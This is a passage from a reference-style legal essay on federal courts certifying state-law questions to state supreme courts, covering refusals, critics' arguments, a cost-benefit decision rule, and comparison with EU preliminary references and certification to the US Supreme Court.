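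The Sixth Circuit's choice not to ask again seems to have rested partly on the Tennessee court's refusal to answer. Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the majority opinion, later suggested that its response had led the panel to "elect against a second certification attempt". A dissenting colleague replied in *Tamarin Lindenberg v. Jackson Natl Life Ins Co* that this overlooked why the Tennessee court had refused. The dissenter had the better argument, because the state justices had named the missing question and invited the Sixth Circuit to send it. The panel did have reason to fear more delay in a suit filed in 2013, but that concern was separate from whether Tennessee was willing to answer.

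It would have been an even worse mistake to read the refusal as a hint about whether the cap was valid. A refusal is evidence about the merits only if the state court is more likely to refuse when it favours one side. That could happen if, for example, justices who are content with a statute refuse the question because the statute stays in force in their own courts anyway. But most grounds for refusal would apply equally whichever side was right, and an unexplained refusal could rest on any of them.

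A refusal with reasons can still help the asking court. When Nevada's justices say the law is clear and name the decision that settles the question, the federal judge can read and apply it. Ohio's court was less helpful in *Dunn*. The federal judge had looked for an Ohio decision that answered the question and found none, and the court told the judge only that one existed.

If the state court refuses, the asking court must decide the case itself. As the Fifth Circuit said in *Jackson v. Johns-Manville* (1986), it must then make the prediction about state law that it had tried to avoid. That prediction is riskier than most, because the federal judges have usually already said that they found no controlling state law.

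The federal court has two alternatives. If the state court refused because something was missing, the federal court can supply it and ask again. Breland suggests that if a state case on the same issue is pending, the federal court could pause its own case until the state court rules.

*GMAC Mortgage v. Nevada Association Services* went wrong at both points. Nevada's justices had accepted a question about the priority of a homeowners' association's claim on a foreclosed house. They then asked the federal judge to clarify within sixty days whether a federal debt-collection statute affected the answer. Neither the judge nor the parties replied, so the justices withdrew their acceptance in 2016. The judge waited for another federal case to end, then in March 2018 followed the Ninth Circuit's prediction of Nevada law in that case. Five months later the Nevada Supreme Court rejected that prediction,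 but the parties remained bound by a judgment inconsistent with Nevada law.

Breland does not estimate how often predictions made after a refusal turn out wrong. The Nevada case is a clear example of a wrong prediction, and *Lindenberg* is a probable one.

### Answers that leave the case open

In twenty of Breland's 240 cases the state court answered some questions and refused others. The asking court may then know more about the law but still be unable to decide the case. In *Badillo v. American Brands* (2001), federal judges asked Nevada's supreme court about medical monitoring, in which a defendant pays for tests to detect illness early. The justices held that needing monitoring was not itself grounds to sue, but that plaintiffs might obtain it as a remedy for some other wrong. They would not say what a plaintiff must prove to get it, because that might depend on the wrong and the parties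 had not properly argued the point.

A general answer can have a similar effect. In *Lutz v. Chesapeake Appalachia* (2016), a federal court asked the Ohio Supreme Court about oil and gas leases, and the justices told it to apply the ordinary rules for reading contracts. Those rules would resolve the case if the leases were clear, but ambiguous leases would require evidence of what the parties had intended, which the Ohio court did not have.

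Asking courts cause some refusals by sending many questions at once. In *Spain v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit sent Alabama several questions about claims against a cigarette maker. The Alabama justices understood that a federal court does not know which answer will matter until it has analysed the whole case, so it asks for all of them. But a state court tries not to decide points that may turn out to be irrelevant, so the justices answered one question and put off the others until the federal courts had ruled on the company's defences.

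### The state judges' side

In *Spain* the Alabama court also said that, as a courtesy, it often answers federal courts' questions on uncertain facts when it would refuse the same question from a state trial judge. This makes refusals look less like indifference. A certified question reaches the justices without the usual work of the state's lower courts, and their answer becomes precedent for people who had no part in the case. Iowa's supreme court has defended the power to refuse, saying it lets a court choose a better case for developing its law.

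State judges also have reasons to want these questions. Campbell pointed out that the US Supreme Court can correct a state court's mistake about federal law, but a state court cannot review a federal court's mistake about state law. The state court has to wait for a suitable case of its own, which may never come. Still, she did not want federal courts to send every state-law issue. She joined the Tennessee court in 2022, after *McClay*, and had earlier worked on the state's attempt to get *Lindenberg* reversed, so she was not neutral about that case.

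Justice Rachel Wainer Apter of New Jersey described an even more selective practice. Her court takes questions only from the Third Circuit. Of the 22 it has received since 2000, it accepted 14 and refused 7, and the other was withdrawn. She said the justices would ordinarily refuse a question if a statute already gave clear guidance, and that certification is most useful for common law, where judges have to make the rule.

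Other state judges have criticized their own courts for refusing. In a 2011 dissent, Justice Stephen Markman of Michigan argued that a court that refuses gives control of the state's law to a lower court of another government. An Arkansas justice wrote in 2016 that if a question clearly meets the requirements, the court "should simply answer" it.

### Breland's proposals

Breland would keep the power to refuse but change the uniform act to limit its drawbacks. Her main proposal is close to a presumption in favor of answering. Unless the interest of justice required otherwise, a state court would have to answer an eligible question from a federal appellate court. It would also have to answer a new question if no case before it raised substantially the same issue.

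The evidence for the rule on appellate courts is mixed. The rule fits Nevada and Ohio, but Alabama refused appeals courts more often than district courts, and all seven of New Jersey's refusals went to a federal appeals court. Neither rule would have required an answer in *Lindenberg*, because the question still had to be determinative and the Tennessee justices thought it might not be.

Her other proposals would probably have helped more there. One would let the state court ask for a clearer or fuller order, and the federal court would have to supply it quickly, perhaps within fourteen days. The Tennessee justices could then have asked for the missing question instead of refusing to answer. As *GMAC* shows, this works only if someone replies to the request.

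Breland would also require courts to explain each refusal at least briefly and to name any decision they think controls. This would take a court little effort, and Nevada already does it every time. It would matter most in Ohio and Alabama, whose courts gave no reasons for 39 of their 49 complete refusals.

Finally, she would set a deadline for accepting or refusing. South Carolina allows its court forty-five days. Wyoming allows thirty, after which the request counts as refused. Campbell asked Beaton, who has never certified a question, whether a deadline would make him more likely to certify one. He said it certainly would, but he doubted that state courts would welcome a deadline, and he worried that an easier procedure would tempt busy federal judges to send them too many questions.

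## Is asking better than predicting? The arguments and their premises

Judges who welcome certified questions, such as Justice Campbell in Tennessee, still don't want federal courts to send every unsettled point. To work out when asking is better, it helps to split the usual case for certification into its premises:

1. Only a state's highest court can settle that state's law.
2. Federal predictions turn out wrong often enough to matter.
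3. An answer also serves people with later cases.
4. These benefits are worth the delay and expense.

The most thorough critic of certification is the law professor Justin Long, who argues in *Against Certification* (2009) that federal courts should almost never certify questions to state courts. He accepts that state courts have the last word on state law, but he does not think federal courts should therefore ask them.

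### Only the state's highest court can settle state law

After *Erie*, this is nearly true by definition. Long compares a federal prediction to an arbitrator's award, which ends a dispute under state law without adding to that law. Since the US Supreme Court ordinarily does not decide questions of state law, a party who loses because of a federal court's prediction cannot appeal to any court that could settle what the state's law is.

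The premise needs a qualification, because legislatures can settle many questions too. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit held that Tennessee's common law did not let Elvis Presley's right of publicity (control over the commercial use of his name and image) survive his death. Tennessee's lower courts had split on this. In 1984 the legislature passed a statute making the right inheritable, and in 1987 a state appeals court held that it was also inheritable for events before the statute.

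Long doubts that losing the chance to appeal to the state's highest court is a special hardship. Most people who lose in a state's lower courts never reach that court either, because in most states it chooses its cases and doesn't take them just to correct ordinary mistakes. A federal litigant hurt by a court's prediction is no worse off than a state litigant hurt by a trial judge's reading of the same unsettled law.

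But a litigant in state court can at least petition the state's highest court, which a litigant in federal court cannot do. Certification gives the federal litigant a comparable chance of being heard there, and perhaps a better one. Oregon's supreme court said in 1991 that, out of courtesy to federal courts, it might take certified questions that it would decline on an ordinary petition. That looks unfair to litigants in Oregon's own courts, but the supreme court could fix it by holding certified questions to the same standard as petitions.

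### How often predictions go wrong

A judge's prediction about unsettled law is wrong only if the state's highest court later rules the other way, as Florida's did in *Schein v. Chasen*. When the judge makes the prediction, there is not yet a settled answer to compare it with.

The best-known evidence comes from Judge Dolores Sloviter of the Third Circuit, who wrote in 1992 that state courts had found fault with "a not insignificant number" of predictions by her court and the district courts below it. Her examples involved Pennsylvania and New Jersey law, but in a passage that Kaye and Weissman quote, she said that all the circuits had similar problems.

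Ripple and Gallagher add an example from the Seventh Circuit, where Ripple is a judge. In *McGeshick v. Choucair* (1993), the Seventh Circuit predicted that Wisconsin's supreme court would not follow a state appeals court's broad reading of the duty to inform patients before treatment. Two years later, the supreme court adopted the appeals court's view. The Second Circuit made a similar mistake in the Lum's case when it discounted Florida's intermediate courts. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a federal court should be slow to depart from a state's appeals courts without asking the state's supreme court.

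Two insurance cases show how hard it is to score predictions. Standard liability policies cover "damages", and in the 1980s companies wanted insurers to pay for cleaning up polluted land. The Fourth Circuit predicted in 1987 that cleanup costs were not damages under Maryland law, and the Eighth Circuit predicted the same for Missouri in 1988. Nash (2003), in *Examining the Power of Federal Courts to Certify Questions of State Law*, reports that Missouri's supreme court rejected the Eighth Circuit's prediction in 1997, holding that the costs were damages. Maryland's highest court agreed with the Fourth Circuit's result in 1993, but said that the federal judges had misunderstood what "damages" meant in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit's prediction was therefore right about the result, but its reasoning could still have misled judges in later cases.

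Lawyers have been collecting federal courts' failed predictions of state law since at least the 1960s. *The Certification of Unsettled Questions of State Law to State High Courts* (Acquaviva, 2010) cites lists in two federal opinions from that decade and several later articles. These lists don't show how often predictions fail, because they leave out the predictions that held up. Trial Magazine, which is written for trial lawyers, quotes a claim that federal courts "often" decide unsettled state law incorrectly, but that claim needs a count to support it.

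Shaull (2019) took a more promising approach in *An Erie Silence*, starting with predictions by federal courts in the Eighth Circuit and looking at how the states' highest courts responded. Some agreed, some disagreed, and some acquiesced or never responded. Silence is hard to interpret because the state court may have been content with the prediction or may not have received a suitable case. Any error rate therefore depends on how one counts the silent cases.

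Even the cases with a response could mislead in either direction. A state's highest court may be more likely to take up a question if the federal prediction looks doubtful, which would make predictions seem worse than they are. State courts also often cite federal opinions about their own law, and a prediction that persuades the state's justices will count as correct even though they might have ruled differently without it.

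A judge deciding whether to ask needs the error rate on close questions, not an average over all predictions. The average would include many nearly settled points of state law, which a competent judge will rarely get wrong. Courts consider certification for the close questions, where the error rate must be higher. If the sources are evenly balanced on a yes-or-no question, a judge can expect to be wrong up to half the time. So the second premise is probably true of close questions, although nobody has measured how often judges get them wrong.

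Wrong predictions matter partly because they are hard to undo. Judge Gregg Costa opened an opinion by admitting that Erie guesses "are just that—guesses", and that the losing side in an old case may want it reopened when the guess turns out to be wrong. The Second Circuit refused such a request in *DeWeerth v. Baldinger* (1994), although New York's highest court had by then expressly rejected the prediction that decided the case.

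### Later litigants

A certified answer binds in later cases, so it removes a reason to choose one courthouse over another. Parties in Tennessee still have such a reason because of *Lindenberg*. Long replies that a gap between the two court systems lasts only until the state's highest court rules, and that plaintiffs and defendants have many other reasons to prefer federal or state court. The reply is sound for questions that soon reach the state court, but the Tennessee gap dates from 2018 and is still open.

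His main objection is that an answer from the state's high court settles the law too soon. If the federal court decided the case itself, the state's lower courts and legislators would remain free to disagree. Certification skips the lower courts, whose differing opinions help a high court understand the problem, and gives the state's justices the last word before anyone else has considered it. Long's example is the Presley case. Because the Sixth Circuit decided the question itself, Tennessee's legislators could read its opinion, the conflicting state decisions and material from lobbyists, and then write a rule. If the Tennessee Supreme Court had answered first, he thinks, they might never have written one.

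That would be a real loss, but the argument is weaker than it seems. A legislature can overturn a high court's common-law rule or its reading of a statute as easily as it can overturn a federal prediction. The court's answer shuts the legislature out only when the question is about the state constitution. The celebrated outcome in Tennessee also didn't help the Presley side, which lost the 1980 case on a rule that the state soon rejected.

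The worry about skipping the lower courts is stronger. It is weakest when cases of one kind keep moving to federal court, as Judge Stras feared in the Amazon battery case. Otherwise the state court can refuse the question and wait for a case to come up through its own lower courts. Long himself suggests a partial remedy: the federal court could explain how it would decide before it asks, so that the state's justices have at least one opinion to consider.

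### Who pays for the answer

Dissenting in *Clay* in 1960, Justice Douglas warned that many litigants "can hardly afford one lawsuit, let alone two", but in *Lehman* in 1974 he wrote that certification saves time and resources in the long run.

Both statements can be true, because the costs and the savings go to different people. In *Lehman*, the judges who already had the case could have ruled without asking, so any saving had to come from later disputes that the answer prevented or shortened. The parties pay for a public benefit, much as the losing side in a test case does.

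The length of the wait is somewhat clearer than the error rate. Seron found a median of six months for an answer. Ripple and Gallagher found that in the last four Seventh Circuit cases with answers, the state courts took an average of 38 days to accept and a little over nine months to answer. They also found that the often-repeated estimate of fifteen months' added delay came from a survey of cases from 1963 to 1975. Four cases are too few to establish a new estimate, but they suggest that the old one is a poor guide to the present.

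The fourth premise, that the answer is worth the wait, cannot be true of certification in general because it depends on the case. In *Hertz Corp. v. City of New York*, a challenge to a city rule against basing car rental charges on where renters lived, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court about state law, hoping to avoid the federal issues. The answer did not let it avoid them, and the Second Circuit reached them just over a year after asking.

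### Does asking show respect for state courts?

Supporters usually say that asking shows "comity", the respect that one court system owes another. Long thinks it shows the reverse. If federal appeals judges saw themselves as subordinate on state law, they would decide the question, expect occasional correction, and be no more embarrassed by it than by a reversal from the US Supreme Court. Instead they write to state supreme courts as equals, or as employers. In 1963 the Fifth Circuit thanked Florida's justices for saving it from "a serious error" and called them "a very real help in the administration of justice", terms an appeals court would never use to thank the US Supreme Court.

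The choice of cases makes him more suspicious. He searched for questions that federal appeals courts certified in the year to 24 September 2008 and found twenty cases. Six concerned insurance, and five concerned injuries or other private disputes. Only three raised a state constitutional question, and only two gave the state court a chance to read a statute narrowly to save it from a federal constitutional challenge. Long argues that if federal judges cared about state autonomy, they would mostly ask about the powers of state government, where a federal mistake harms the state most. He concludes that boredom drives much of the practice, and quotes a federal judge who called some of these common-law questions the "dullest" on his docket.

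Concern about mistakes would explain the sample at least as well as boredom. A judge who cared only about the harm from wrong predictions would also ask often about insurance, because a wrong prediction about a standard clause affects many policies. Insurance disputes are also common in federal court. To tell boredom from concern, we would need to know how often judges predicted the answers to equally doubtful but more interesting questions.

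State judges could end the practice by refusing to answer, but most keep answering. Long offers two explanations. A state's highest court gains influence over its own legislature and lower courts when a federal court sends it a question, and its judges may also find refusing awkward. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit once wrote that a refusal amounted to telling the federal judges that they were "out to lunch". Still, Ohio, Nevada and Alabama refused more than a third of the requests in Breland's count.

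Long's deeper objection is to the idea that each court system should keep to its own law. State courts decide federal questions every day, and their opinions help shape national law. Long fears that if federal judges treat state law as a matter for state courts alone, people will come to think that state judges shouldn't decide federal questions either. He would rather have both systems interpret both kinds of law and argue with each other. That is an attractive picture of how law develops, but the people whose cases supply the arguments have to live with the results. It is also hard to find signs that a few dozen certified questions a year have made state judges more timid about federal law.

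Long concedes that his preferred system can fail when a state agency is a party. If a federal court wrongly holds a regulation invalid under state law, the agency must obey and may have no way to bring the question before the state's highest court. He lists four remedies, including certification and giving the agency's reading the benefit of the doubt.

### One case or two

Nash raises a doubt about legal power. When a federal court certifies a question, he asks whether a single case moves to the state court and back or the state court opens a second case.

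If certification involves only one case, the state judges are deciding part of a federal lawsuit. They may have no right to do that, because Article III of the Constitution gives the federal judicial power to federal judges. If there are two cases, the state court is using its own power, which avoids that problem. But then the federal court has abstained while another court decides, which *Meredith* does not allow in an ordinary diversity case. The two-case view therefore satisfies the Constitution, but the one-case view fits better with the statute that lets federal courts hear diversity cases. Nash thinks lawyers cannot switch between the two views depending on which objection they are answering. For example, a state court may find facts in its own case, but not when it is deciding part of another court's case.

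He prefers the two-case description and believes that courts could adjust the rules to fit *Meredith*. A conflict of purpose would remain, because diversity jurisdiction is meant to let outsiders avoid state courts, and certification sends the decisive question back to one. That is harmless only if a state's highest court is much less prone to local bias than its trial courts, an assumption he calls "a thin reed".

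The objection is a poor predictor of what courts will do. *Lehman* was a diversity case with no federal issue, and the Supreme Court still recommended certification. But the justices did not explain how that fits with *Meredith*, so they did not answer the reasoning behind the objection.

A better reply is that a federal forum never protected anyone from a state's law. Mainspring's insurer could have a federal judge and jury, but under *Erie* it would still be bound by whatever definition of "fortuitous" Arizona's justices adopted. Certification changes the timing, because the justices adopt the definition during the insurer's own case. Local bias could then matter if they shaped the rule with these parties in mind. The risk is smaller than in a state-court trial, because the federal court still finds the facts and enters the judgment.

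A party who chose federal court to get a federal reading of state law loses something when the court certifies the question. Courts partly allow for this by considering who requested certification. The First Circuit has looked unfavourably on requests from plaintiffs who chose to sue in federal court, and the Fourth Circuit on a request from a defendant who moved its case out of state court after the trial judge there ruled against it. This addresses tactical requests but doesn't help a party who opposes certification. In *Planned Parenthood Cincinnati Region v. Strickland* (2008), the Sixth Circuit sent Ohio's supreme court a question about an abortion statute although both sides, including the state's attorney general, had argued that the federal judges should decide it.

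### Questions without a complete case

Sometimes the question a state court answers turns out not to matter to the case. The clearest example is *Policano v. Herbert*, in which a prisoner challenged his New York conviction in federal court. In 2006 the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court several questions about the state's murder law, and the state court answered, with two judges dissenting. The federal judges then read the trial transcripts more closely and found that they could decide the case on other grounds. The state court's answers were still binding law in New York.

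The requirement that a question be determinative should prevent this, but the New York case shows that its success depends on how well the asking court reads the record. The federal judges can avoid the problem by ruling out every other ground for deciding the case before they ask, though they would then have to ask later.

Federal judges may also discount the state court's answer. In *McGrath v. Toys "R" Us*, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court about an award of lawyers' fees. The state court said, among other things, that the trial judge had not abused her discretion by making the award. The Second Circuit replied that this did not resolve whether the award was reasonable, and sent the case back to the trial court. Long reads this as a federal court treating a state court's answer as advice. A kinder reading is that the state judges had settled the legal standard and the Second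 Circuit considered applying it a federal job. Either way, the parties paid to have the question answered and still had to litigate the award.

### The burden on state courts

Each certified question takes time that the state's justices could have spent on an appeal from their own citizens. The burden looks modest, however. Ripple and Gallagher counted the questions that each federal appeals court certified in the five years from 2015 and compared them with a survey of 1990 to 1994. Their figures add up to 228 recent questions, up from 191. The Ninth Circuit accounts for the whole rise, going from 23 to 84, and California's adoption of a certification procedure after 1995 must explain some of that. The other appeals courts together fell from 168 to 144. The recent questions came in about 158 cases, or roughly 32 a year across the country. District courts send more, which these figures leave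 out.

Ripple and Gallagher also point out that no state has abandoned the procedure and that several have widened it. Delaware amended its constitution in 2007 so that its supreme court could take questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. Georgia began accepting questions from federal district courts as well as appeals courts. States would be unlikely to widen the procedure if it were overburdening their courts.

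### A simple decision rule

Under these arguments, a federal judge has to weigh how likely and how harmful a mistake would be against the burden of asking. The following rule combines these factors. It is this reference's own illustration, and no court uses it.

Let *e* be the chance that the judge's prediction is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is. Let *r* be the chance that the state court refuses to answer. Let *d1* be the loss from delay if the state court answers, and *d0* the loss from delay if it refuses.

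A judge who predicts faces an expected loss of *e* × *L*. A judge who asks will, with probability 1 − *r*, get an answer that removes the risk of error, at a cost of *d1*. With probability *r* the state court refuses, and the judge has spent *d0* and must predict anyway. Asking is better if

(1 − *r*) × *e* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *d1* + *r* × *d0*.

Suppose a wrong prediction does 100 units of harm, the chance of refusal is 0.2, and the delay does 15 units of harm if the court answers and 8 if it refuses. The expected harm from asking is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6. If the judge has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected gain from asking is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, so the judge should ask. If the chance of error is 10 per cent, the gain is only 8, and the judge should predict. The two options are equal when the chance of error is 17 per cent.

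That threshold depends heavily on *L*, and *L* rises when the same question recurs. The 100 units might be the harm to the parties in this case alone. If the prediction will also govern ten later disputes before the state court corrects it, and each adds 20 units of harm, *L* becomes 300. Even a judge with a 10 per cent chance of error should then ask, because the gain rises to 24. Multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar suits, can raise *L* in the same way. The Seventh Circuit has declined to certify questions partly because they were unlikely to come up again.

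| Situation | *L* | *r* | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 0.2 | 17% |
| The question will recur in ten more disputes | 300 | 0.2 | about 6% |
| Little is at stake and the question won't recur | 50 | 0.2 | 34% |
| The state court refuses 57 per cent of questions | 100 | 0.57 | about 26% |

The last row uses the rate at which Michigan's supreme court once refused questions from the Sixth Circuit. Refusals matter less than one might expect because each one wastes only 8 units in this example. They would matter much more in a state whose highest court takes two or three years to refuse.

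The rule leaves out some of the critics' concerns. It gives no weight to state judges' time, and Long would also count the loss of a federal opinion that state courts and legislators could have considered. It assumes that an answer removes all risk of error, but the answer in *McGrath* did not. It adds together losses to strangers and delays to the parties, as if one could make up for the other. And it depends on *e*, which judges must estimate for their own predictions and which has the weakest evidence of any quantity in the rule.

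Disagreement among judges helps somewhat with that estimate. Acquaviva describes *Holmes v. Kimco Realty* (2010), in which Walter Holmes slipped on ice in a New Jersey shopping-centre car park on his way back from a Lowe's hardware store. He sued Lowe's, and by the time he learned that the landlord was responsible for the car park, it was too late to sue the landlord. His case therefore depended on whether New Jersey would hold one of several tenants liable for a shared car park. Earlier decisions under New Jersey law pointed in different directions. The Third Circuit predicted, by two votes to one, that New Jersey would not hold the tenant liable.

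On those facts, it would be hard to put the chance of error below 17 per cent. The question could arise wherever shops in New Jersey share a car park, and the prediction decided Holmes's entire claim. Against certifying, he had fallen in 2005 and had already waited five years. New Jersey had accepted certified questions for about a decade by then, but Holmes did not ask the court to send one, and the judges did not do so on their own.

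## A duty to ask instead of an option: European references and questions to the US Supreme Court

The Third Circuit did not have to ask New Jersey's justices about Holmes's fall, and the justices could have declined to answer. In the European Union, by contrast, some courts must ask, and the court that receives the question normally has to answer. A federal appeals court can also send a question to the US Supreme Court, but the Court has not accepted one since 1981.

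### Who must ask under Article 267

National courts in all 27 EU member states apply EU law in ordinary disputes about taxes, consumer loans or residence permits. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what EU law means, but nobody can appeal to it from a national court. Instead, Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a national judge pause a case and send the CJEU a question about the meaning or validity of EU law, which is called a reference for a preliminary ruling. As in certification, the national court keeps the case and applies the answer.

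Any national court may refer a question if it needs the answer to give judgment, but a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so, because no higher national court can correct its mistakes. The duty is meant to stop a country's courts from building up a body of rulings that conflicts with EU law.

The same reasoning would require federal appeals courts in the United States to certify questions, since nobody normally reviews their predictions of state law, but *Lehman* left the choice to them.

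### The three exceptions

The leading case on the limits of the duty is the CJEU's *CILFIT v Ministry of Health* (1982). Italian textile firms had paid a health inspection levy on imported wool and argued that an EU regulation on animal products prohibited it. The ministry replied that the regulation did not cover wool, and that this was too obvious to need a reference. Italy's Court of Cassation, whose decisions could not be appealed, asked the CJEU whether it had to refer a question even when there was no reasonable doubt about the answer.

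The CJEU recognized three exceptions. A court of last resort need not refer a question if no possible answer could affect the outcome, or if the CJEU has already decided the point, even in a case that was not quite the same. It may also decide for itself if the correct answer is so obvious that there is no reasonable doubt.

The exception for obvious answers is narrower than it sounds. National judges must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of the other member states and to the CJEU. They must also consider that every language version of an EU law is equally authentic, that EU terms may not mean what they mean in national law, and that the law may have developed since its adoption. The number of language versions to compare has grown from seven in 1982 to twenty-four now.

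Justice Rehnquist's test in *Lehman* was far looser because it let a court rely on its own belief that it could resolve the issue. The European test is better designed to catch mistakes like the Second Circuit's about Florida law because it requires judges to consider how others would read the same law. It still depends on the judges' estimate of what others would think, but the Second Circuit panel, which had already split two to one, could hardly have called the answer obvious.

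The European duty also involves no weighing of costs, unlike the decision rule in the previous section. Under *CILFIT*, a reasonable doubt is enough to require a reference, even if the sum in dispute is small and the question will never come up again.

### Loosening the duty, or explaining its exceptions

In 2021 Michal Bobek, an advocate general at the CJEU, urged the court to relax the test. Advocates general are members of the court who give it independent opinions before it rules. According to Debrecen Sun's *The Court should revisit its case law* (2021), Bobek pointed to a "staggering increase" in references and the court's limited resources. He thought it unfeasible to require courts of last resort to refer a question whenever there was any reasonable doubt.

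The case before him concerned a contract to clean Italian railway stations. Italy's Council of State had referred questions in 2017 and received an answer in 2018, but the parties then wanted it to refer more. According to the press release *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), the CJEU kept the three exceptions and held that an earlier reference in the same case did not end the duty to refer. It accepted that a provision can have several possible readings without raising a reasonable doubt. But a court that knows other courts have disagreed about the provision must be particularly careful before calling its meaning obvious.

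Verfassungsblog's *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust* (2021) took the judgment as a sign of how little the CJEU trusted national courts. *Cilfit Still Fits* describes the changes as tinkering, but one has proved important. A court of last resort that does not refer a question must now give reasons showing which exception applies.

In *Remling* (2026), the CJEU considered how that requirement applies to a busy court. The authorities had refused a residence permit to a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children because he already held one in Spain. On appeal, the Dutch Council of State thought existing EU case law clearly answered his argument. Dutch law allowed it to dismiss such appeals in a couple of standard sentences. Its immigration judges had decided 11,047 cases on the merits from 2020 to 2023, 85 per cent of them in that way. They told the CJEU that explaining every refusal to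 refer would take a lot of time.

The CJEU held in March 2026 that a national court must give specific and concrete reasons for not referring a question whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody has requested a reference, and that standard sentences are not enough. The national court can keep its reasons short if the question is irrelevant or the CJEU has already answered an identical one, and it can adopt a lower court's reasons if they cover the point. It will usually need to say more if it considers the answer obvious.

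Small and Moriarty, whose life-insurance question the Ninth Circuit declined to certify, would have had a good argument under this rule. The rule at least lets the losing party see whether the court thought the law was clear or the question was irrelevant.

The reasons matter all the more because a party cannot force a reference. Under *CILFIT*, Article 267 is not a remedy for the parties, and a court need not accept a party's claim that a question exists. A court that wants to avoid a reference can still write a paragraph calling the answer obvious. Giving reasons also takes considerable work. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral*, a comment on a 2024 judgment that extended the requirement to Slovenia's system for granting leave to appeal, warns that applying it rigorously threatens effective decision-making in the highest national courts.

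### Why the CJEU rarely declines

State supreme courts can refuse a certified question for almost any reason or none, but the CJEU has no such general discretion. In *Remling* it described the procedure as a dialogue that begins only if the national court considers a reference appropriate and necessary. The CJEU therefore normally accepts the national court's view that it needs an answer, and refuses only if the request falls outside its jurisdiction or is inadmissible, for instance because the question is hypothetical. The request must also explain why the answer matters. The Italian Council of State failed to do this for part of its second reference about the cleaning contract, and the CJEU held that part inadmissible in *Consorzio Italian Management and Catania Multiservizi SpA v Rete Ferroviaria Italiana SpA* (2021).

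The CJEU's official figures do not count refusals separately. The court closed 458 references in 2025, counting joined cases once, and 327 of them ended in a judgment. Another 55, or 12 per cent, ended in reasoned orders, which the court uses both to refuse inadmissible requests and to answer questions whose answer is already clear. The remaining 76 closed for other reasons, such as withdrawal or transfer. The rate of outright refusal is therefore probably well below that of Ohio, Nevada or Alabama, and perhaps close to the 10 per cent rate for questions certified by the Third and Ninth Circuits.

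A court that must answer can't control its caseload by choosing which questions to take. In *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, Gaudissart, the CJEU's deputy registrar, reports 645 new references in 2025, including 65 that went on to a lower EU court. The CJEU closed 561 references that year and had 772 pending at the end of the year. It took 16.9 months on average to dispose of a reference, slightly less than the 17.2 months in 2024.

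References sometimes arrive in bursts. Italian courts sent 110 in 2025, half of them in February, largely because of a wave of lawsuits by migrants over whether their home countries counted as safe. Nevada's supreme court could refuse the seven matching requests it received in 2014, but the CJEU normally has to dispose of each reference. It can, however, join similar cases and answer repeated questions by order.

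### The urgent procedure and the General Court

The CJEU has two ways of shortening the wait. An urgent procedure covers cases about borders, asylum, and cooperation between states in civil and criminal matters, where someone may be in detention or a child's custody may be at stake. It took 3.4 months on average in 2025, about a fifth of the usual time. Gaudissart counts only four cases in which the court used it that year. The CJEU's annual tables list 32 requests for it that year. The court turned down 11, and 16 lapsed because the reference was withdrawn or closed first. A separate expedited procedure, open to other subjects, took 7.4 months.

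Mckesson's question would not have qualified for the urgent procedure, since his case concerned damages arising from a protest. A rule giving priority to every case involving a constitutional right would admit far more questions, and each would delay the others. The European procedure is fast partly because the CJEU refuses to use it often.

The other change brought in judges from the General Court, the EU's lower court, which since October 2024 has answered references in six areas: value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, compensation for air passengers, and trading in greenhouse gas allowances. Agence Europe's *2024 was marked by internal reform of EU institution* names Regulation 2024/2019 as the basis for this change. National courts still send every reference to the CJEU, which keeps those that raise an independent question about, for example, the treaties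 or fundamental rights. By the end of 2025, national courts had sent 99 references in these areas, and the CJEU had passed 79 to the General Court and kept 11.

The transfer slightly reduces the authority that makes an answer worth waiting for, although the CJEU can review the General Court's answers in exceptional cases. The loss is probably small in these technical fields, which already have a lot of case law. It is too soon to tell whether the transfer will shorten the wait. The CJEU's own backlog of references still grew by 19 cases in 2025.

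### Questions to the US Supreme Court

A federal appeals court that is unsure about federal law can send questions to the US Supreme Court under section 1254(2) of title 28 of the United States Code. It sends a certificate that describes the case and the relevant facts and states each question of law separately and precisely. The Supreme Court may give binding instructions, or call for the whole record and decide the case itself.

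Congress first created a procedure of this kind in 1802, and for some cases it was the only way to reach the Supreme Court. The justices accepted 72 certified questions from 1927 to 1936, but only 20 in the next ten years, the last of them in *United States v. Rice* (1946). They have accepted questions in only three cases since. In *United States v. Barnett* (1964) the Fifth Circuit asked whether the governor of Mississippi had a right to a jury trial for criminal contempt. In 1974 the Fourth Circuit asked whether retired judges could vote on rehearing a case before the full court. In *Iran National Airlines v. Marschalk* (1981) the Second Circuit asked three questions.

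When the Supreme Court dismissed a certified question in *Wisniewski v. United States* (1957), it said that an appeals court should settle its own judges' disagreements and decide the cases before it, except in rare instances. The last dismissal appears to be *United States v. Seal* (2009). A jury had convicted James Ford Seal of kidnapping over the 1964 killings of two black teenagers in Mississippi. The full Fifth Circuit split evenly on whether the prosecution had come too late, then asked the Supreme Court. The justices dismissed the question without answering it, although two of them wrote that it deserved an answer.

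The Supreme Court therefore encourages federal courts to certify questions to state courts but almost never accepts certified questions itself. A fair explanation is that if an appeals court misreads federal law, the losing party can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the justices can also set it aside and have the lower court reconsider, as they did in Mckesson's case. They choose nearly all their cases and don't want appeals courts choosing for them. By contrast, a state supreme court cannot review a federal court's reading of its state's law, as Justice Campbell pointed out, and the CJEU cannot review a national court's ruling on EU law.

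### How the four features combine

The table treats European courts of last resort separately from other national courts, since only the former have a duty to refer.

| Procedure | Must the court ask? | Must the other court answer? | Fast track | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification to a state's highest court | No | No | Generally none | The asking court, and later courts applying that state's law |
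| Article 267, lower national courts | No | Yes, if admissible | Urgent and expedited procedures | The asking court, and other national courts facing the same issue |
| Article 267, courts of last resort | Yes, with three exceptions | Yes, if admissible | Urgent and expedited procedures | The same |
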